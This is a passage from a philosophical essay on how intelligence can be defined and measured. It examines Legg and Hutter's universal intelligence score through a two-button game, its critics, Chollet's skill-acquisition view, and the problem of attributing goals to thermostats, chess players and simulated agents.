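Swapping the weights reverses the order of "always A" and "always B", but the learner still scores 0.3375 and ranks first. A defender of averaging would hope for this result, because the learner beats both fixed policies whichever goal counts for more.

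Next, we return to the original weights and give each environment a twin with the same weight but the sign of every reward reversed. In the twin of environment 1, pressing A gives a reward of −1 and pressing B gives 0. A fixed policy loses in the twin whatever it gains in the original, so both fixed policies score 0. The learner still averages 0.9 in the original environments and averages −0.1 in the twins, where it presses the button with the negative reward only once. Its score is 0.8 × 3/8, or 0.30. A perverse learner that tries both buttons and keeps the *worse* one scores −0.30.

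| Policy | Original weights | Weights swapped | Original weights, with twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Try both, keep the better | 0.3375 | 0.3375 | 0.30 |
| Try both, keep the worse | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | −0.30 |

The learner's lead still depends on how much each goal counts and how soon success has to come. Without the twins, "always A" wins if environment 1 counts more than nine times as much as environment 2. This happens if environment 1's program is four bits shorter, which makes its weight sixteen times as large. With weights of 1/4 and 1/64, for example, "always A" scores 0.25 and the learner about 0.239. In a shorter game with the original weights, the learner only ties with "always A" over three rounds and loses to it over two.

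### Reversed rewards

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, prove a general version of the result about twins. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 and define a twin for each agent as well as for each environment. An agent's twin acts as the agent would if it mistook every reward for an equal punishment, and vice versa, so the perverse learner is the ordinary learner's twin.

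An agent's twin in an environment's twin earns the negative of what the agent earns in the original environment. If every environment also has the same complexity as its twin, then summing over all environments gives the agent's twin a score of −Υ(π), the negative of the agent's score. An agent that ignores rewards is its own twin, because mistaking rewards for punishments doesn't change what it does. Under this condition, its score equals its own negative, so it must be 0.

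The proof requires negative rewards, which Legg and Hutter's original formula excludes. It also requires each agent's expected total reward in each environment to exist and to lie between −1 and 1. The most important assumption is that twins are equally complex. This holds only for some choices of the *reference machine*, the idealised computer whose programs determine *K*. Alexander and Hutter show that suitable machines exist by requiring every program to start with one of two keywords, which indicate whether to read its rewards as written or reversed. They prefer such machines because rewards are positive and punishments negative only by convention.

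An agent can ignore rewards and still be intelligent. The theorem covers only how well agents serve goals that reach them through the reward signal, not how well they pursue goals they already have. Deep Blue, for example, chooses its moves from the position on the board and ignores any reward signal. Under a symmetric machine its score is therefore exactly 0, the same as a stone's, because for every environment that rewards good chess there is an equally weighted one that punishes it. A brilliant mathematician who ignored the tester's prizes and worked on her own theorems would also score 0.

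The perverse learner has found out exactly as much about the buttons as the ordinary learner, after the same two presses, and it uses the knowledge just as consistently. Alexander and Hutter compare such an agent to a person who gets every answer wrong in a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every answer right. One could assume that the agent wants punishment and measure its intelligence by its score without the minus sign. Alexander and Hutter decline to choose between this measure and the original score. On their account, the original score measures performance, and the score without the minus sign measures the ability to push rewards consistently to an extreme.

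Dropping the minus sign makes the measure fairer only to agents whose goals are reversed in every environment. An agent that sought rewards in half the environments and punishments in the other half could be just as skilful, yet its gains and losses might cancel out. To credit its skill, the tester would have to know what it wanted in each environment, and would again be judging the agent by its own goals.

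### When every pattern counts equally

The twins left the learner with a positive score because each button kept giving the same reward. A more radical average removes this regularity too, by letting each button give a reward of 0 or 1 in each of the ten rounds, independently of what it gave before. There are then twenty rewards to set and 1,048,576 ways to set them. If all of these count equally, every policy scores exactly 0.5, including the learner, the perverse learner and someone who flips a coin, because a button's reward in one round gives no information about its reward in the next.

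David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known theorems of this kind, the "no free lunch" theorems, in 1997. The theorems concern methods of searching a finite set for the item with the highest or lowest value. Any two methods that never examine the same item twice do equally well on average, if the average gives equal weight to every possible way of assigning values to the items.

Some critics have concluded that a universal measure of intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem does not apply to Υ, because Υ does not weight environments equally. The theorem also gives no reason to think that all policies are equally good in the actual world, where a button that has worked nine times usually works the tenth time. In the four cases where each button always gives the same reward, "always A" averages 0.5 and the learner 0.7. Legg and Hutter add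 that some other theorem might put an upper limit on the scores of computable agents, though they know of none.

Still, the choice of goals matters even after averaging. If all possible patterns of reward count equally, the learner and the coin-flipper get the same average score. Their scores under Υ differ only because it gives some environments more weight than others, so whether the difference reflects intelligence depends on whether there is a good reason for those weights.

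### Who sets the weights

The weights depend on the reference machine. A program that takes 3 bits on one machine may take 13 on another. For any two machines, the lengths can differ by at most a fixed amount, which is the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. This limit is enough for many purposes, but a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024, and 4 bits were enough to put "always A" ahead of the learner.

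*Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but still describes the measure as free of subjective criteria. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Hutter was much less confident by 2015, when he and Leike called the measure "entirely subjective" in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

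They prove three results, each of which holds for any margin of error, however small. First, an AIXI that uses the wrong machine can come within that margin of the lowest possible score. Second, for any fixed AIXI, a tester can choose a machine on which it scores almost 0 while other policies score almost 1. Third, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which its score is within the margin of the best possible score.

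Giving nearly all the weight to one environment can make the scores misleading. For example, suppose an environment with weight 0.999 gives the maximum reward forever to any learner that presses A in the first round, and nothing ever to any that presses B. If two learners differ only in which button they try first, the one that tries A will score more than 0.999 and the other less than 0.001, even though neither is cleverer in any ordinary sense.

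A defender can object that nobody would use such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, so the results do not show that rankings vary wildly among reasonable machines. But it is hard to say which machines are reasonable. They report that one attempt to find the most natural machine, based on how easily machines can imitate each other, failed because the calculation has no solution. One could also accept only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but somebody would have to choose the standard machine.

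Alexander and Hutter suggest that the dependence on the choice of machine may be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure intelligence at chess, for instance, a tester could choose a machine on which environments involving chess have the shortest programs. That seems right, but accepting it means accepting most of the relativity claim, because choosing the machine would then be a way of choosing which goals matter.

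In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments but criticize the preference for simplicity. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they point out that people mean very different things by "simple". Legg and Hutter's appeal to intelligence tests does not answer this. The tests may show that people prefer simple continuations of a series, but they don't show that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

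Dominitz and Manski would start from decision theory, which can rule out some choices without weighting the environments. One option *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one. In the first version of the button game, a learner could press A first, stay with it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switch to B. This learner averages 1 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2, so it dominates both "always A" and the learner that always tries both buttons. A learner that does the same but starts with B dominates "always B". So we can reject all four policies in the table without deciding how much each environment counts.

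The two new learners remain, and neither dominates the other. With the original weights, the one that starts with A scores 0.3625 and the other 0.35, and swapping the weights swaps the scores. As Dominitz and Manski describe, nearly everyone agrees on rejecting dominated options, but there is no single best way to choose among the rest. Rejecting dominated options is enough to show that a policy that learns can beat one that does not, whichever goal the tester favours, but it cannot put all agents in one order, as Υ is meant to.

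### Goals that a reward cannot state

Even with perfect weights, Υ would cover only goals that a reward can express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues studied rewards that depend only on the present state and action, as is common in machine learning. They found that such rewards can specify the behaviour somebody wants for many tasks, but proved that they cannot do so for some.

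Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a button A and a button B, and its owner wants it to use the same button in both rooms but doesn't mind which. A reward based only on the current room and button assigns one number to each of the four combinations. The two acceptable policies, "A in both rooms" and "B in both rooms", together use each number once, and so do the two policies that use different buttons. The acceptable pair therefore always earns the same total as the unacceptable pair, so no choice of numbers can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones, as the owner's goal requires.

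Υ avoids this particular problem because its environments can base a reward on the whole history. One environment in *Universal Intelligence* rewards an agent only when its action differs from the one before, and an environment that rewards repeating an action would suit the robot's owner. A reward based on history could also have suited the person in the drought who wanted to tip no water away.

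Υ averages over all computable rewards, which leaves out a few goals that someone might have, though the gap is minor. Suppose somebody wants a machine to press its buttons at random. A random policy amounts to picking one of many fixed plans by chance, so its expected reward is an average of what those plans would earn, and at least one plan must do as well as that average. No reward based on the record of presses can therefore make random pressing better than every fixed plan.

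### Dividing by resources

A different objection is that the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, depends on resources as well as intelligence. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, an online essay, adopts Legg and Hutter's verbal definition, then imagines that Bill Gates gives the writer ten billion dollars. The money greatly increases the writer's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but surely not his intelligence. The essay concludes that we should divide an agent's ability to achieve its goals by the resources it uses, and calls the result "efficient cross-domain optimization".

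The objection is sound against the verbal definition but does not affect the formula. In the formula, the agent is only a policy, and money belongs to the environment. The gift moves the writer from an environment where he is poor to one where he is rich, and Υ already covers how he would act in both. Only resources inside the agent, such as memory and computing speed, can raise Υ.

Legg and Hutter don't want to divide performance by the resources used, such as brain size. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not think it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency important, but as a separate quantity. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy efficiency of computing systems, also starts from a measure of intelligence that depends on performance.

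Dividing by resources also produces odd results for very simple devices. Suppose that pressing a button takes one unit of computing resources and remembering the resulting reward takes another. "Always A" then scores 0.25 per unit and the learner only about 0.169. With the weights swapped, "always B" comes first. In both cases a policy that learns nothing ranks first, and which policy that is depends again on which goal has more weight.

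What counts as a resource can also depend on what someone wants. A business may spend money to save time, while a retired collector may have plenty of time and want only money. To combine money, time, energy and memory in one denominator, someone has to decide how many dollars an hour is worth, and that depends on what the resources are for. Dividing by resources therefore leaves the goal in the numerator and adds a second set of preferences to the denominator.

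### Skill and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or build it in beforehand. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a given scope of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from anything it was prepared for.

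Chollet's definition handles the fixed policies well. "Always A" is perfect in environment 1, but it acquired no skill there, because its makers built the answer in. The learner starts with no information about which button gives the reward and masters either environment after two presses. The definition also explains why Deep Blue seems less intelligent than its chess suggests. It avoids the problem with the rat too, because a system gets no credit merely for having a small brain.

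This definition changes how we credit success by measuring efficiency, but someone still has to decide what counts as a skill. The perverse learner starts with the same knowledge as the ordinary learner, has the same experience and settles on a button just as quickly. The only difference is that the environment rewards one learner's choice and not the other's. If the tester reverses the rewards, the perverse learner becomes the one that acquires skills efficiently.

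Chollet defines intelligence relative to a scope of tasks, so the choice of goals is explicit. He thought a useful measure should focus on tasks that suit humans, and he designed the ARC puzzles, the forerunners of ARC-AGI-3, with this in mind. A system would get no credit for quickly learning to do things that no human can do or cares about. That may be reasonable for comparing machines with people, but the measure then depends on that purpose.

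### Tasks of human interest

Recent writers who use Legg and Hutter's formula have made similar choices. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* replaces the sum over all environments, which nobody can compute in practice, with a finite list of tasks. Each task is weighted by difficulty, and the system gets a score between 0 and 1. The new formula is easy to apply once someone has supplied the list, but leaving chess off the list, or adding ten varieties of it, will change the ranking.

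Legg and Hutter have moved some way in this direction in a long report they co-wrote on what may follow human-level AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the score to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum, with AIXI as its theoretical endpoint, but describes this use as "not literal". If the set of all computable tasks seems too broad, the report says, one could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest", or give such tasks more weight. A strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. The report also defines artificial superintelligence partly by superhuman ability in virtually all areas "of human interest and activity".

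There is a good practical reason to score a system only on environments that interest people. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised program may beat AIXI on a short list of tasks. A general learner is bound to win only as the list grows broader. A list of everything that interests people is broad enough to reward learning, and it still leaves out a vast number of environments that matter to nobody. But the restricted score then depends on what people want, because it measures how well a system can do the things they care about or will come to care about.

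How much this restriction excludes depends on the meaning of "future". If every possible interest counts, even an interest in a remote digit of π, it excludes very little. If only likely interests count, a machine's score could change because people had taken up new hobbies, even if the machine had not changed.

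## How a system is judged to have a goal

Judging each system by its own goals can keep people's interests from affecting a machine's score. A chess program would be judged on chess, a spider on catching flies, and the mathematician who ignores the tester's prizes on proving theorems. But someone has to decide what each system's goals are, and if observers can choose them freely, they can make anything count as intelligent by choosing a goal it already achieves.

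If the goal of Pinker's toadstool is to sit exactly where it sits, it succeeds every day. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a rock's goal might likewise be to roll down a hill, or to convince everyone who looks at it that it is a rock. They also describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. A resident who has turned the dial to 17 will say it has failed, but an observer who takes its goal to be 20 degrees will say it never fails.

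In each case the observer watches what a thing does and then calls that its goal. Everything achieves a goal chosen this way, so we learn nothing about the toadstool, the rock or a world chess champion by finding that each achieves its goal. To avoid this, an observer needs a reason to attribute one goal rather than another.

### The resident and the repairer

In 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances people can take towards a physical system. *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett* (McCarthy, 1989) illustrates two of them with an alarm clock. Someone who takes the physical stance looks at the gears and the spring, or at the quartz crystal and the circuit. Someone who takes the design stance considers only what the clock does and how to set it, like a hotel guest who never wonders whether it is mechanical or electronic.

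The third is the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes Dennett's description of it as interpreting a thing's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its choices. Dennett holds that people may take this stance towards anything whose behaviour it helps them predict.

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from reward), used Dennett's idea to complete McCarthy's definition of intelligence. In a 2016 note, *The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton accepted McCarthy's view that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, but said that whether a system has a goal depends on the relation between the system and an observer. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), he added that a system counts as achieving goals if people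 can understand it more usefully in terms of its outcomes than its mechanisms.

Sutton's example is a thermostat. Suppose a resident sets hers to 20 degrees on a winter evening, then opens a window for ten minutes. If she thinks of the thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, she can predict that the temperature will fall and then recover, without knowing whether the device contains a metal strip or a chip.

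A week later the room is at 26 degrees and the radiators are still hot. Assuming that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees now leads to the wrong prediction, that the heating will be off. The repairer checks what is closing the circuit to the boiler, finds that two contacts have stuck together, and predicts that the heating will stay on until someone separates them. A description of the mechanism is more useful to her than a description of the goal, and would be even if she were only cleaning a working thermostat.

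According to Orseau and colleagues, Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They explain that it is a borderline case because its mechanism ("start heating if the temperature is below the setting") and its goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting") are about equally simple to describe. A falling stone is better described by its mechanism. Newton's laws directly predict that it follows a parabola, while someone who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain that path. The network that proposes moves in the go program AlphaGo is better described by its goal. It plays well even without searching ahead, and a description of its mechanism would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, whereas its goal of winning at go takes one line to state.

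The toadstool fails Sutton's test. If its goal were to sit in its old place, an observer should expect it to make its way back after a child kicks it across the lawn, much as Romeo finds a way past the wall. But toadstools cannot walk, so the observer can predict that it will lie where it lands. The observer could change the goal to "sit wherever it happens to be", but this predicts nothing that the mechanism doesn't already predict. A marble in a bowl is a little harder, since it returns to the bottom whenever someone pushes it up the side. But gravity and the shape of the bowl predict that too, along with the marble's speed and how far it will overshoot.

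Under Sutton's test, a system can have a goal even if nobody wants the outcome. If the owners of a house die and leave the heating on, a neighbour can still predict the indoor temperature from the thermostat's goal, although nobody wants the rooms warm. Whether the thermostat itself wants anything is a separate question.

### An engineer who needs no goals

If having a goal depends on the observer, then under the amended definition intelligence does too. The thermostat would lose whatever intelligence it has when the repairer opened the cover, and regain it when she left. Similarly, an engineer who could follow all of Deep Blue's calculations in her head could predict every move without assuming that it had the goal of winning. For her, Deep Blue would have no goal and therefore no intelligence. That seems wrong, because it would still play just as well.

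A defender can reply that observers choose which descriptions to try, but not how well those descriptions predict. In the lecture *How the Mind Works*, Pinker asks why a man named Bill got on a bus. Bill wants to visit his grandmother and knows that the bus goes to her house. If he hated seeing her, or knew that the route had changed, he would not be on it. Pinker doubts that any future science will predict Bill's behaviour better than this explanation does. Someone who thought Bill's goal was to sit on a bus seat could not predict where he would get off.

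The reply shows that goals do not depend on an observer's taste. Two residents who know the same things about a thermostat can use its goal to predict its behavior equally well, even if one of them insists that machines have no goals. But goals still depend on what the observer knows and can calculate, so the reply doesn't resolve the case of the engineer.

A defender of Sutton's definition can answer the case of the engineer by pointing out that she could also calculate what Deep Blue would have done if its opponent had played differently. In most games against weaker players, she would find that Deep Blue would have made different moves and reached the same result. This pattern exists whether or not she needs to think of Deep Blue as having a goal to predict its next move. On this view, having a goal consists in such a pattern, and the goal's usefulness to ordinary observers is only evidence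 for it. This departs from Sutton's wording, but it seems an improvement because a machine's intelligence then no longer depends on who is observing it.

### Ten lost games

The designer of a learning system often knows its goal, having written it into the program as a reward. In an interview on AIhub, Sutton calls reward "a modern way to formulate the goal". Other observers have to infer the goal from the system's behaviour, and their reasoning is circular. They need to know the goal to judge how skilful the system is. But to infer the goal from what the system brings about, they have to assume it is fairly skilful, because an unskilful system may bring about something quite different from its goal.

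Suppose a man loses ten games of chess out of ten. He has failed completely if he was trying to win and succeeded completely if he was trying to lose. When his opponents are strong, we can't tell from the score which he was trying to do, since almost anyone would lose to them either way.

If a chess player loses ten games in a row, the result is more informative when his opponents choose their moves at random. Random players seldom checkmate anybody, so to lose to them by checkmate ten times, never resigning, he would have to steer each game towards his own defeat, which takes a good understanding of chess. Behaviour can therefore sometimes show that a player is skilful before we know what he wants. But it doesn't follow that he wanted to lose, since he might want to win, see which moves are good, and still always play the one he considers worst.

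Observers can explain any surprising action by changing either what they think the person wants or what they think of his knowledge and reasoning. If they expect Bill to visit his grandmother and he takes a bus that does not go to her house, he may be visiting someone else, or he may be wrong about the route.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Computer scientists call the task of working back from behaviour to a reward *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised all the rewards that would make it so. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because every policy then earns the same total and so every policy is optimal. Zero reward fits a chess champion, our losing player and someone who moves at random. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*,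 an introduction to the subject, calls such solutions "silly", but nothing in the behaviour rules them out.

Ng and Russell excluded the reward that is zero everywhere by looking for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. If someone always presses button A, a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B gives a wider margin than zero for both. This method requires the observer to assume that the person is pressing the right button.

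Other researchers assume instead that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. How often someone presses each button then indicates how much more she values one than the other. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make a similar assumption, that an agent values both reward and keeping its choices varied. They show that an observer can then identify the reward by watching the agent act in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates for later rewards. So more observation helps, provided the observer already knows how the agent turns rewards into actions.

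Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer doesn't know this. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward *R* and a *planner* *p*, a rule that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. The pair (*p*, *R*) explains a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

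Even an observer who already knows the whole policy, and so could learn nothing from further observation, cannot rule out any possible reward. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because one planner returns that policy whatever reward it receives.

For a chess player who makes the move most likely to lose in every position, at least five explanations fit:

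| How the player chooses | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best move for the reward | Losing |
| Takes the worst move for the reward | Winning |
| Makes these moves whatever the reward is | Nothing |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | Each move the player in fact makes |
| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | Every move except the ones the player in fact makes |

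When several explanations fit, people usually turn to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do for environments, and show that the razor doesn't help here. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner changes the first row into the second. The two signs cancel out, so the moves stay the same, and the program is barely longer.

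None of the last three rows needs a program much longer than the simplest possible explanation. Given any planner and reward that explain the moves, a short program can run the planner on the reward to produce the policy, and a few more lines can turn the policy into any of these three rows. This holds only for reasonable programming languages. As with the reference machines of Υ, someone could design a language in which a favoured explanation has the code "0" and all the others are enormously long.

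Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the explanation people would accept as right is longer than these, because it has to include the details of human error. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that assumes people always do exactly what they want can omit such details. An observer who preferred the shortest explanation would then conclude that people never make mistakes, or that they want nothing at all.

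This has serious practical consequences for a machine meant to find out what someone wants and then provide it. If every reward remains possible, then whatever the machine does, its result under at least one of those rewards will fall short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### What breaks the tie

People constantly judge what others want and how well they reason, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

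An observer of the chess games could make either kind of assumption. If he assumes that people generally choose what serves their ends, he will infer that the man who lost ten times to random players wanted to lose. If he assumes that people who enter tournaments want to win, he will infer that something went badly wrong in how the man chose his moves. Both assumptions are sensible and they usually agree, but here they lead to opposite conclusions, and the observer can't tell from the moves which one to give up.

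The observer might look beyond the man's moves. He groans after each defeat and buys a book on openings, so presumably he wanted to win. This is good evidence only because we assume that people groan when they are disappointed and buy such books to improve. The groan and the purchase are also behaviour, and a planner with the opposite reward can produce them too.

With a machine, an observer could also examine the program, which the theorem leaves out because it concerns only behaviour. The program could show whether the machine follows a stored list of moves or searches for moves that lead to a result. It may still not show whether the machine is trying to win or lose. If the program gives each move a number and plays the move with the lowest, the number could measure how good the move is for a player trying to lose, or how bad it is for a player trying to win. Alexander and Hutter had the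 same difficulty with learners that seek punishment.

### Agents and devices

Several researchers have tried to measure how far a system has goals at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg turned Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. They describe a *device* by the output it gives for each input, and an *agent* by a goal that it pursues, usually but not always choosing a best action. Before seeing any behaviour, their observer considers the two types equally likely. Afterwards,

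*P*(agent) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*ᵈ)

where *M*ₐ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and *M*ᵈ is the same average for devices.

The method was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four possible goals was to reach a particular balloon. A device could respond only to its last move and whatever was in the square ahead. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of *M* for each type. A lower number means a better explanation, and each extra point means the behaviour is about 2.7 times less probable under that type.

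| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The difference of 6.85 in the second row means that an agent is about 940 times as probable as a device. The third row shows that a system can be rather bad at reaching its goal and still count as having one, which makes the relation between goal and skill less circular. This works because the list has only four goals. A wandering path fits "reach the blue balloon" better than it fits the other three goals or any simple set of reactions, but if the list had thousands of goals, another might fit better.

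The verdicts depend on what the observer takes into account. Orseau and colleagues did not include avoiding walls in their list of goals, though they note that one might be tempted to attribute that goal to the triangle in the fourth row. They also think the simple rule about turning makes it unnecessary. The triangle in the fifth row counts as an agent only because the method allows agents to change their goals. Without that allowance, the number for agents is 92.14, and the triangle is judged to be a device.

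For the engineer with unlimited computing power, the advantage of talking about goals has a fixed upper limit if the list of devices includes every possible program. One of those programs takes a goal and works out how to reach it, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that program to the description, however complicated the agent's behaviour is. Orseau and colleagues consider measures of simplicity that also count computing time, which greatly weaken this result.

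### A mouse and some cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure a degree. For a given goal, they model something that achieves it with a certain level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. They choose the level that best fits the observed behaviour and compare the model's predictions with blind guessing. For a single decision among *n* actions, the score is

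average of ln *q*(action) − ln(1/*n*)

where *q* is the probability that the model gives to the action the system takes. They call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, since entropy is a measure of randomness.

In one example, a mouse stands between two places, sees which one has cheese, and moves left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

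The maximum score for a single decision is ln *n*, where *n* is the number of available actions. A toadstool can do only one thing, so *n* is 1 and its score is 0 for every goal. This answers the problem of free attribution, because something that could not have acted otherwise gives no evidence of a goal, however well its situation fits one.

A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits the idea of measuring how likely a result is to be an accident, though they say one could make the score negative for a mouse that does worse than chance. The unsigned score suits the case of the man who lost ten games to random players, because it would show that he probably didn't lose by accident, but not whether he wanted to lose.

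"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested its measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to cross from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. In the first experiment, a good policy acted at random more and more often, and its score fell towards zero. The second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. Measured against the stated goal, the best policy's score went down, because more policies can reach a large target and so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying to. When the method instead searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one explained its path very well.

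That result shows that inferring goals from success can be misleading. The measure indicated a goal that the experimenters had not set, because the agent had no reason to visit the other squares. The result also illustrates why a poor chess player's losses to masters give little evidence that the player wants to lose.

Goals can again be attributed too freely if the observer includes the wrong things in them. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over results, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leaving out the actions themselves. For the same reason, they think we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. But someone has to choose which results to include, and a system strongly directed at something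 nobody thought to measure may get a low score. MacDermott and colleagues also note that the method needs access to the environment to try out other policies, and that it may take too much computing for large problems.

### Frames of reference

Abel and colleagues draw a general conclusion from such choices, using an argument they describe as purely philosophical. Following earlier work, they say that a system has *agency*, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, if it meets four conditions. It has a boundary between it and its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its actions to what it encounters in pursuit of that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system does not settle. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

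They illustrate the boundary with physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can be counted as part of the person or of the surroundings. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in a causal model. For goals, they argue that some further principle is needed to exclude the zero reward. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but it follows the same fixed rule all year.

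Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples don't show that. A passenger's speed also depends on the frame, but it has a definite value once she chooses to measure it against the train or the track. Similarly, once an observer has fixed the four balloons and the list of devices, they can calculate whether the triangle counts as an agent. Some frames are also better than others for a given purpose, and Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain. Physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has yet found such rules for agency, and Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of frames to future work.

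Where an observer draws the boundary around a system can alone reverse his judgment of its skill. Suppose the man who lost ten games very much wanted to win, but a bookmaker who had bet against him was whispering bad advice to him. An observer who draws the boundary around the player sees someone who failed ten times, while one who includes the bookmaker sees a pair that made money on every game.

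## Whether a being that wants nothing can be intelligent

The man who lost ten games of chess may have wanted to win or to lose, but nobody doubts that he wanted something. Step (5) of the argument from desire is that whoever solves a problem must be the one who wants it solved. This implies the ownership claim, that a being that wants nothing is not intelligent. We can test the claim with thought experiments that remove every want, but these only show what we are willing to call intelligent. Experiments on people cannot remove every want, but they show how caring more or less about doing well affects test scores.

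### A contented sage

Imagine a sage who wants nothing to change. He was once the best engineer in the province and still has all his skill. On the standard account he has no problems, because there is no gap between how things are and how he wants them. But he still has desired states, such as the roof of his hut keeping the rain out, which it does. If a storm tore the roof off, he would want it back and would know how to mend it. So he wants things and is intelligent, which is consistent with the ownership claim.

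The sage is a problem for anyone who measures intelligence by how far a being gets what it wants, because by that measure people could become more intelligent by giving up goals. Like the toadstool, he has no unmet goals, since he has given up every goal the world didn't already meet. He would therefore count as more intelligent than an engineer who has twice failed to bridge a wide river, even if the engineer knew far more.

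Suppose the sage comes to want nothing at all, not even for things to stay as they are, so that he would not mind starving. The ownership claim implies that he stopped being intelligent on the day he lost his last want, which might have been for a cup of tea. Losing that want changed nothing he knew or could work out, so it is hard to believe that it ended his intelligence. One could say instead that his intelligence faded as his wants did. But then, of two engineers with the same knowledge and skill, the one with fewer wants would always be less intelligent, which is also hard to believe.

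The relativity claim causes less trouble here. A villager who needs a bridge can ask whether the sage could design one, which gives us a goal to judge him by. The sage won't design it, because he doesn't care whether the villager gets across the river. He would score zero on any test, much as an agent that ignores reward scores 0 on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric measure. If intelligence is a conditional ability, that score doesn't show that he lacks it, because he could still design the bridge if he came to want to. This fits what the villagers would probably say, that his talent is going to waste. But then nobody watching him could tell him from a man who had forgotten all his engineering.

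### Rooted to the ground

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, "a race of sentient, intelligent creatures" who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather (quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, 2018). They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but no disposition to act. According to Milligan's *Whimsical Desires*, Strawson uses "action" to mean overt public behaviour, so the Weather Watchers can still think. One of them might want the sun to come out and be glad when it does, without being inclined to do anything about it.

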